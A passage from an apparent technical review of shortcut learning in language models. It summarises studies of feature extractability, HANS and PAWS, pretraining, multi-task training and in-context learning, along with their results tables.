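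The evidence for a turning point between 1 and 30 billion words is limited despite the number of runs, because it rests on one public model. That model's training data also included news and web text, which the other twelve models' data did not. The 1-million-word models were smaller, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million. The trend from 10 million to 1 billion words is less confounded, since those models are the same size and were trained on the same mix of sources. Warstadt and colleagues dropped one feature, the presence of two antonyms, because only RoBERTa-base could learn it even when it was the only feature that predicted the label. The finding that models represent linguistic features early therefore applies to features chosen partly because small models could represent them.

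The BabyLM Challenge, in which teams pretrained models on 10 or 100 million words of text meant to resemble what a child encounters, later reused six of the 20 tasks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports mostly negative scores, as the 2020 results would predict. Models again did better on tests of grammatical knowledge than on tests of whether they prefer to use it. For example, one model on the leaderboard in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) scored 71.6% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one (chance is 50%). The same model scored −3.8 on the feature-preference tasks, on a scale from −100 to 100.

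A few of the small models did much better. ELC-BERT, described in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), lets each layer take a learned mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. Its average score was well above zero, and on some tasks it beat Llama 2, a model pretrained on far more text, so the amount of text is not the only thing that matters. The kind of text seems to matter less, since *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that child-like text has no effect on these scores.

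### Extractability

Probing classifiers, which are trained to read a property of a sentence from a model's internal representation of it, can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT still fails on HANS. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a model uses a feature depends on its extractability, meaning how easily it can be read from the model's representation, relative to that of competing features.

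They measure it by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the feature's value for every example when the receiver already has the model. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train a classifier on everything sent so far, and the better it predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block costs. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half with the feature. If the classifier catches on after 50, the total is little more than 50 bits. If it never catches on, the total is 1,000 bits or more. The relative extractability of a core feature t and a spurious feature s is

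description length of s / description length of t

so a high value means that the core feature is the easier one.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were minority examples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers match, with a description length about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

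They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature is agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but leaves the singular noun, which makes a minority example. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of minority examples at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was more extractable, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models could learn it with no minority examples.

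Part of that correlation may come from how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. For the grammatical feature, they trained the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, which are the minority examples. Both correlated quantities therefore partly measure how fast the same model learns from minority examples. The experiment with numbers shows the same pattern without this problem, because there they could test the core feature on its own. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause.

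If models prefer the features that are easiest to decode, pretraining can reduce reliance on an unknown spurious feature by making the core feature easier to decode than its rivals. Learning the core feature would not be enough on its own. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a test with small networks that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. New classifiers built on those networks relied mostly on the easy feature when both were highly predictive. Simplicity bias also affects the representation itself. *What shapes feature representations* (2020) reports that a network tends to enhance whichever feature is easiest to decode before training starts, sometimes even when a harder one predicts the label better.

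The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A feature of the prompt determined whether a positive or negative continuation earned the reward. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

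When training included no minority examples, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts where the features disagreed if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. Tasks with harder core features needed a larger share of minority examples, at 1%, 5% and 50% for three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the hardest task, which involved counting spaces, a high share of minority examples also made the model's reward fall sharply on prompts with both features, possibly because the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

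Minority examples also helped less than the researchers hoped. They show that the spurious feature is not enough for a positive continuation, but not what to do when the core feature appears without it. On prompts with only the core feature, adding minority examples clearly helped in the ratings task but did not reliably help in the others. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs in which training had at least partly worked.

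### The same test inside a prompt

The same test can be applied to in-context learning, in which a large language model learns a task from labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples labelled 0 or 1. In each prompt, the labels fitted both the dataset's own task and a rival feature. For instance, every positive review might be of a film and every negative one of a restaurant. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples for which the task and the rival feature implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

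Of the two versions, davinci had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred sentiment to competing features such as length, punctuation or the word "food". On CivilComments comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and the identities mentioned. The two versions differed most on tasks with pairs of texts. For MNLI, the table gives the share of answers that followed the competing feature instead of entailment.

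| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Source: government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Source: government text or telephone speech | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Hypothesis longer or shorter than premise | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

A model with far more pretraining than RoBERTa-base still followed word overlap on about 70% of these examples. Post-training may explain the difference between the versions, but they also differ in pretraining data. If post-training included tasks like MNLI, text-davinci-002 may have been responding to a familiar task, and its result would be weak evidence of how it treats spurious features in a new one.

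Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the dataset's own task. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, davinci started at 39.5% and text-davinci-002 at 59.1%. An instruction describing the task raised these figures by 1.6 and 12.2 points, and using meaningful label words instead of 0 and 1 raised them by 11.9 and 7.1. Both methods only state the task, so neither requires knowing the rival feature. Replacing half the examples with ones that contradict the rival feature does require knowing it, and added only 12.9 and 9.4 points. In fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base often changed its preference with a far smaller share of contradicting examples, although eight examples is a small number in any setting.

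In the talk cited earlier, He presented a related experiment that planted a spurious feature, such as a punctuation mark, in a prompt of film reviews. The researchers measured the accuracy gap between reviews where the feature pointed to the right label and reviews where it pointed to the wrong one. GPT-3 had a large gap when the feature predicted the label perfectly. The gap shrank when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0, and when the prompt had 32 examples instead of 8. It also shrank when the feature appeared in 20% of the examples instead of 50% and predicted the label correctly 90% of the time instead of always.

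He concluded that pretraining and scaling had so far consistently made models more robust. But *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts planted in their prompts. A larger model is presumably better at picking up any regularity in its examples, including one the user didn't intend.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether training could produce an in-context learner that ignores spurious features. They trained transformers from scratch, mostly on image representations, so their results are about the training method, not existing language models. Each training sequence contained labelled examples in which a spurious feature correlated with the label, followed by queries in which it didn't. On Waterbirds, the trained model outperformed group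 DRO at almost every number of examples. But it had learned to ignore the background in those particular photographs, and it failed on tasks with other spurious features.

Their work also provides some of the causal evidence on extractability that Lovering and colleagues lacked. They used image representations from a pretrained model, DINOv2. A simple classifier could recover the type of bird from these representations with about 95% accuracy, but the background with only about 65%. With ordinary training, in-context learners had a gap of only about five points between common and rare groups. The researchers then added a fixed vector to every representation to mark the background, so that a simple classifier could recover the background perfectly. The labels and the information about the bird stayed the same, but ordinary training now performed far worse than the robust method.

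Training on many invented tasks with varied spurious features worked better. The resulting model handled new animal categories with almost no sign of relying on the spurious features, and did well on the original Waterbirds. But it still failed completely when the background was marked as strongly as above. The best version also received group labels with its examples, so the spurious feature was not unknown.

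### Repeats on current models

A 2026 project ran the test on a much larger set of features, using an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its write-up, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, covers 37 features of short passages, from their language to whether they contain lies. The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 663 pairs of features, each with the correlation running in both directions. The writer thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story.

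In one pair of features, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. A model trained to separate code from prose learned to classify by language, so it put Spanish prose with the code. Across all the pairs, a single strength score per feature predicted most outcomes, much as chess ratings predict games. Scores estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the model would use in a held-out pair 92.4% of the time. The ranking of features was similar in other models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

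The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Like title case in the 2020 experiments, these alter almost every word. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. With a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features gained strength, harmfulness most of all, but most remained weak. Much larger models therefore still prefer some conspicuous features to those a safety classifier would need.

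Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually moved the model towards it, and in the 27-billion-parameter model this worked even when that feature was lying. Minority examples also helped, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Adding a whole group of minority examples (for instance, adding Spanish prose labelled as prose and then testing on English code) worked for 69% of feature pairs. It failed mainly when the spurious feature was much stronger than the intended one, especially if the intended feature was one like lying.

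Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, propose a possible source of these preferences, which is that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their data. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, with conflicting facts written in different styles. The model then gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style one in 64% of tests, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the misspelled one in 60%. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

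To test their explanation, they attributed the biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often other texts agreed with each group. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. When other texts mostly agreed with one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about people whom no other text mentioned. The experiment tested which facts a model learns, not how it classifies, but a similar process could explain why pretraining shifts feature preferences. The model would favour any feature that had accompanied consistent information in its earlier training, whether or not that feature determines the label in a new task.

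### From artificial features to real tasks

Artificial features let researchers hold everything else fixed. When RoBERTa-base relies on a verb form rather than the word "the", it does so without any indication that "the" is spurious, and it can't have learned this from the training labels. This is direct evidence that pretraining can favour a core feature over a competing feature that no one has identified as spurious.

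The core features in these tests are much simpler than those in real tasks, though. Each linguistic feature in the 2020 experiments is a single grammatical property, while entailment depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer such combinations, and they note that RoBERTa-base still adopts surface rules on tasks like MNLI. Entailment is harder to extract than the presence of an "-ing" verb, while the competing surface features are just as easy to extract as in the tests.

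Real data also contain many spurious features. When the Redwood project tested six correlated features together, the rankings from tests of feature pairs no longer held reliably. Even with two features, the direction of the correlation could change which one the model learned. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, the model learned to use confidence instead. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of training runs produced a model that used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

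The tests also depend on a researcher's judgement about which feature is right. Someone might want to sort passages by language, or reviews by whether they concern films or restaurants, and a preference for meaning or sentiment would then be the error. Text-davinci-002, for example, was hard to steer towards word overlap, even with instructions and examples favouring it. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they chose all their features by hand, and suggest clustering the data to find features that nobody has thought of.

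## Fine-tuning experiments on benchmarks with a known shortcut

In real tasks, the core feature is much harder to learn than a verb ending, but the training data usually contain some minority examples that help teach it. Tu and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps under those conditions, using MNLI with HANS for inference and QQP with PAWS for paraphrase identification.

They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, along with a base-sized BERT that started from random weights. Each model trained for 20 epochs (passes over the training data) instead of the usual three or four. They kept the version of each model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, so neither training nor selection used any knowledge of word overlap. The figures are average accuracies over five random seeds.

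| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT without pretraining did no better on HANS than the overlap rule, which scores 50%. It also did poorly on MNLI, so it may have learned little. However, ESIM, an older network design without pretraining, scored 78.1% on MNLI but only 49.1% on HANS. Pretraining raised BERT base to 62.5% on HANS, and RoBERTa's larger text collection added another 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size. In-distribution accuracy on MNLI also rose, whereas group DRO's gains came with some loss of average accuracy.

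There was no such improvement on PAWS. Every model in the table scored closer to the overlap rule's 31% than to the 69% of a model that always answers "not a paraphrase". BERT without pretraining beat pretrained BERT base, probably because a weaker model applies the shortcut less consistently, which moves its score towards 50%. The test set is small, so differences of two or three points mean little.

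### The minority-example account

Tu and colleagues explain both results by the minority examples in the training data. Besides the 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, they counted 247 in QQP, where the two questions consist of the same words but are not paraphrases. They argue that pretraining lets a model generalise from a small number of such examples, but not infer a pattern that is absent from the training data.

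To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment examples by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. This lowered accuracy on HANS for every model, while removing the same number of random examples left it unchanged. After 6.4% of the data was removed, most of the pretrained models were near 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest.

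This is good evidence that pretraining alone doesn't make these models rely on grammar rather than overlap on MNLI. It's weaker evidence about the 727 examples, because the experiment removed 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs. The models may well have learned from thousands of pairs with high but incomplete overlap. Removing those pairs also makes overlap a better predictor in the remaining data, so the experiment strengthens the shortcut as well as removing evidence against it.

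BERT base did best on the part of HANS for which MNLI has the most counterexamples, as the account predicts. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI contradict only the loosest version of the overlap rule, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. The model scored 75.8% on that part of HANS, 59.1% on the part where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, and 52.7% on the part where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

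The gain from additional pretraining follows a different pattern. RoBERTa base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%, 11 to 13 points above BERT base on every part, although Tu and colleagues describe the gain as mainly on rearranged words. MNLI has only about 110 full-overlap counterexamples to the two narrower versions of the rule combined. Either RoBERTa can learn from very few examples, or what it learns about rearranged words carries over to the other constructions.

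### Why PAWS needs more examples

QQP also has minority examples, yet pretraining helps little on PAWS. Tu and colleagues propose that this is because the PAWS pattern takes more examples to learn. They fine-tuned the pretrained models directly on each challenge set, with up to 11,990 training examples. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples.

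PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more levels of grammatical structure. A typical pair starts from "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and swaps "poor" and "rich". Accuracy within PAWS also falls as sentences get longer and more complex, which supports the explanation.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. The same 30 templates generated the HANS training and test examples, so a model can score 100% by learning to recognise templates. PAWS has no templates, so its slow curve is more informative than the fast one for HANS. If thousands of dedicated examples don't bring a model to 90% on PAWS, it's not surprising that 247 scattered through QQP do very little.

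### Why longer training helps

In-distribution accuracy stopped rising after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues attributed this to BERT base's slow learning of minority examples, defined here as non-entailments with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for MNLI as a whole.

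This delay makes sense because full-overlap counterexamples are rare. There are only 727 among the 393,000 training pairs, so with 32 pairs in each training step, one appears about every 17 steps. They are also too few for average accuracy to show whether the model has learned them.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the late gains, because accuracy also rose on minority examples outside the training set. Tu and colleagues leave open why a large pretrained model generalises from so few examples instead of memorising them. Longer training helped in other studies too. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy in all its settings. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that longer training led models to stop using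 the overlap rule in inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension.

### Natural pairs with high overlap

Joshi and colleagues' comparison of HANS with high-overlap pairs from MNLI's held-out data shows how much unfamiliar grammar may contribute to the failures. In the MNLI pairs, more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. A model that relies on overlap will do much better on entailments than on non-entailments, so the gap between the two measures its reliance.

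BERT base got 99.2% of the entailments in HANS right but 12.9% of the non-entailments, a gap of 86.3 points. On the MNLI pairs, it got 96.4% and 82.5% right, a gap of 13.9 points. For RoBERTa large, the gaps were 43.7 points on HANS and 3.5 on MNLI. The stronger model therefore relies less on overlap by either measure, but the problem appears much more serious on HANS than on the MNLI pairs.

The natural pairs may understate a model's reliance on word overlap. A model can get many high-overlap non-entailments right by using the negation shortcut. Up to a fifth of the words in a hypothesis can also be absent from the premise, and those words may reveal the answer. HANS removes most of these clues, so the true reliance on overlap probably lies between the two estimates.

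### Variation between runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and in the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

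On the HANS non-entailments with rearranged words, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On the simplest kind, which swaps the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied less across models on the other non-entailments, mostly because they all did badly. On passives, every model predicted "entailment" at least 96% of the time, whether or not that was correct.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one training reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that runs that handle rearranged words well and runs that don't lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings where one can move between models without raising the loss.

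All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining made the better solution reachable for BERT base but did not determine whether a given run would reach it. Some of the variation may be due to short training, since these models trained for three epochs and the minority examples take much longer to learn. But with 20 epochs and five seeds, Tu and colleagues still found a standard deviation of 3.4 points on HANS for BERT base, compared with 0.9 for RoBERTa base. A comparison of two pretrained models based on one run of each is therefore unreliable.

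### Model size and training code

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned pretrained models of many sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They did this once with a widely used Hugging Face training program and once with their own.

| Model | Parameters | HANS, Hugging Face program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT medium | 41.7 million | 51.0 | 52.0 |
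| BERT base | 110 million | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT large | 340 million | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT base | 11 million | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 80.0 | 82.1 |

From BERT tiny to BERT medium, accuracy rose from 64% to 80% on MNLI but barely changed on HANS. These small models are pretrained too, so pretraining alone isn't enough. Parameter count isn't the deciding factor either, because ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, does well with 11 million parameters. Bandel and colleagues also found that larger models rely less on word overlap, and they present evidence that the difference comes from the pretrained model, not from fine-tuning.

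BERT base scores in the table differ by 15 points between the two programs, even though Bhargava and colleagues say the architecture was the same. They suggest batch size as a possible reason for their program's greater variation between runs. Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT base had ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Training details can therefore affect scores as much as more pretraining does, so comparisons are safe only within a single set-up. RoBERTa still beats BERT at the same size in both programs.

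They also tested whether fine-tuning on biased data destroys grammatical knowledge the model already had. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added modules called adapters. This should have helped if fine-tuning were destroying that knowledge, but all four models did worse on HANS than with ordinary fine-tuning (57.2% against 72.0% for BERT large, for example), although each adapter result comes from a single run.

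In another experiment, RoBERTa large was trained on MNLI pairs that were hard for it, and it did well on both MNLI and HANS after about 25% of the training data. When another 13% was added, it lost its performance on HANS. The researchers could not find a similar subset for BERT base, so the effect may be specific to RoBERTa large, but it suggests that extra majority examples can undo what a model has learned from minority examples.

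A good score on HANS also doesn't mean the bias is gone. Bhargava and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on hard MNLI pairs after inserting random characters into 30% of the content words. BERT base's accuracy fell by 28.9 points on contradictions and rose by 18.2 on entailments, so the damage made it answer "entailment" more often. RoBERTa base showed a smaller shift in the same direction, losing 8.4 points on contradictions and gaining 11.9 on entailments. Damaged words reduce overlap, so a model that only counted shared words should have answered "entailment" less often. One possible explanation is that the models default to "entailment" when some overlap remains but they can't detect subtler cues.

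### What a model represents and what it uses

A model can fail on minority examples because its internal representation lacks the core feature, or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight. To distinguish these causes, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, freeze all but the last layer of the fine-tuned network and train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

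The new layer can only reweight what the network already represents. Its worst-group accuracy therefore shows how well a simple classifier can extract the core feature from the representation, and its improvement over the original layer shows how much of that information the model had but did not use. Because the method needs group labels, it is used here as a measurement, though it can also reduce reliance on the shortcut.

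They applied it to MNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature. DeBERTa, in the last two rows, is a newer pretrained model than BERT.

| Model | Average | Worst group | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| BERT base | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| BERT large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa base | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

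Pretraining raised BERT base's worst-group accuracy by 40 points and its average accuracy by only 23. Most of the worst-group gain came from a better representation, since worst-group accuracy with a retrained last layer rose by 28 points. The model also made better use of its representation, as retraining the last layer added 19.4 points without pretraining but only 7.7 with it. For DeBERTa base, retraining adds only 1.9 points. This supports the more hopeful theory that pretraining supplies new features.

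However, pretraining alone does not supply all the useful features. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a last layer on BERT base before any fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. Fine-tuning on MNLI raised it to 73.8%. For DeBERTa large, it rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. Pretraining evidently makes the core feature easier to learn from the biased data, which is close to what Tu and colleagues concluded from HANS.

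Using a better pretrained model also helped more than telling the training method which feature was spurious. BERT base trained with group DRO and early stopping reached 73.5% worst-group accuracy, while DeBERTa base reached 80.4% with ordinary training. Retraining the last layer did not improve the group DRO model, so group DRO seems to have worked mainly by correcting the weights on features the model already had. These results all concern negation, which depends on single words, and may not hold for overlap.

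In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning reproduced the older results, averaging 52.4% on HANS over three seeds for BERT base and 74.5% for RoBERTa base. Retraining the last layer did not improve on ordinary training for natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network can't reweight grammatical patterns that are spread across the three labels. Another possibility is that the MNLI data used for retraining had too few examples like those in HANS.

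Their main experiment comes closer than HANS to testing unknown features, because no person listed the features in advance. A language model proposed surface patterns from unlabelled training examples and wrote them as short pieces of code. The researchers kept ten patterns that were associated with a label in MNLI. Another model then edited sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three patterns that only BERT relied on were all associated with contradiction.

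On CivilComments, the extra pretraining had no such benefit. Ravuru and Srivastava found that both models relied on all ten patterns discovered there, and RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. With a retrained last layer, the two models scored about the same, at 72.1% and 71.8%. RoBERTa apparently represented the necessary information as well as BERT but used it slightly less well, possibly because the web text it was pretrained on links group names with abuse.

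### Larger models and post-training

Models much larger than RoBERTa can still learn the overlap rule from MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both scored between 92% and 94% on MNLI with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. On the HANS non-entailments they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, below the 56.2% that Joshi and colleagues found for RoBERTa large, which has about a twentieth of the parameters.

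The minority-example account predicts roughly this result. At the full dataset's rate, 1,000 MNLI pairs would include only about two full-overlap non-entailments, while RoBERTa large trained on all 727. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for fitting the labels when the prompt recommends the overlap rule and rewarding it for fitting them when the prompt warns against the rule. This method requires knowing the shortcut, and it raised the two scores only to 47.5% and 50.3%.

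A high MNLI score may itself depend on shortcuts, even in current models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), models that answer directly, whatever their size, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI after researchers deleted all the nouns from the sentences. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. To rule out memorisation, the researchers wrote 368 new items, and all eight large language models again coped better with damaged items in MNLI's style than with items free of its usual cues.

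Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of model sizes in post-training, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with a planted pattern. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document contain an irrelevant date. In another, the correct answers to maths problems all lie between 1 and 5. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They used three training methods, which produced 162 models in total, and tested the models on more varied questions.

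The methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct response, and DPO and KTO, which learn from judgements of good and bad responses. Raising the share of patterned examples from 10% to 90% often made little difference. With dates in the correct answers, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning rose from 39.9% to 42.3%. The worst result came from a dataset in which the planted correct answer was always "no answer". Accuracy on it fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO.

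Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust but call the evidence inconclusive, and their detailed results show no steady trend. The move to 90% lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by about 1.9 points, the 8-billion model's by 4.1 and the 3-billion model's by 2.7, averaged over the maths and document tasks and all three methods. With supervised fine-tuning on the "no answer" data, the largest model's score fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%. Two of the three instruction-following tasks provide little evidence either way, because most models scored at or near zero on them from the start.

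The small changes elsewhere are weak evidence of robustness. Even in the 90% condition, a tenth of the examples lacked the pattern, which is about 50 times the share of full-overlap counterexamples in MNLI. Many of the planted patterns are also harmless on the test questions. For example, a model that has learned to put a date in every answer could rely heavily on that pattern without losing any accuracy.

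Ordinary post-training data also contain such patterns that nobody planted. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the open model Tülu 3, and found unintended behaviours such as rejecting true facts when a question has a particular format. They attribute these behaviours to separate batches of post-training data, each of which pairs the behaviour it is meant to teach with its own incidental features.

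## Adding labelled data from other tasks

Pretraining barely improved accuracy on PAWS, probably because QQP has too few counterexamples to the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues therefore tried multi-task training, the other generic remedy.

### How the tasks share a model

The multi-task model has one pretrained encoder (BERT or RoBERTa), which all the datasets share, and a separate linear output layer for each dataset. MNLI's layer chooses among three labels and QQP's layer between two. Each training step uses 16 pairs from the target dataset and at most 16 from the auxiliary datasets, in proportion to their sizes. Training minimises the sum of the average losses on all the datasets, each with a weight of 1:

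L = L_target + L_aux,1 + L_aux,2 + L_aux,3

Tu and colleagues tried other weights and saw no significant change. Each output layer learns only from its own dataset's labels, so inference data can affect the model's answers about paraphrases only by changing the encoder.

They chose inference and paraphrase identification because both require comparing the meanings of two sentences.

| Target dataset | Tested on | Auxiliary data |
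|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | SNLI (549,000 pairs), QQP (364,000), PAWS (60,000) |
| QQP | PAWS | SNLI (549,000 pairs), MNLI (393,000), HANS (30,000) |

Crowdworkers wrote SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI, under the same instructions as MNLI, so adding it mostly gives the MNLI model more data for the same task.

### Results

The figures are average accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

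| Test data | BERT base, target only | BERT base, multi-task | RoBERTa base, target only | RoBERTa base, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 (0.1) | 83.7 (0.3) | 87.4 (0.2) | 86.4 (0.2) |
| HANS | 62.5 (3.4) | 68.2 (1.8) | 74.1 (0.9) | 72.8 (2.4) |
| QQP | 90.8 (0.3) | 91.3 (0.07) | 91.5 (0.2) | 91.7 (0.04) |
| PAWS (Quora) | 36.1 (0.8) | 45.9 (2.1) | 42.6 (1.9) | 51.7 (1.2) |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9 (0.3) | 52.0 (1.9) | 49.6 (1.9) | 57.7 (1.5) |

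Auxiliary data raised accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS by 9.8 points for BERT base and 9.1 for RoBERTa base, which is several times the variation between runs. Both models also improved on the part of PAWS built from Wikipedia sentences. On HANS, BERT base gained 5.7 points, but neither RoBERTa base nor RoBERTa large improved. RoBERTa large scored 77.1% without auxiliary data and 75.7% with it.

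In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, rising slightly on QQP and falling by about a point on MNLI. BERT without pretraining also showed a gain on PAWS, probably because it was a weaker model. That doesn't explain the multi-task models' gain, since they were slightly better at QQP, the ordinary paraphrase task.

The multi-task models still do poorly on PAWS, though. Their best score, 51.7%, is well below the 69% from always answering "not a paraphrase", and further below the 85% that Zhang and colleagues reached with BERT and about 12,000 PAWS pairs. Training on nearly a million pairs from other sources therefore led to a much lower score than using a small set that targets the known shortcut.

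The gain on HANS is less certain than Tu and colleagues' significance test suggests. They report a standard deviation of 3.4 points for single-task BERT in one table and 0.2 in another, for what appears to be the same set of runs. The larger figure is more plausible, because the same model's scores on the three parts of HANS have standard deviations of 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2. The gain is significant at the level they report (p < 0.001) if the standard deviation is 0.2, but p is about 0.01 if it is 3.4, which is still reasonable evidence that the gain is real.

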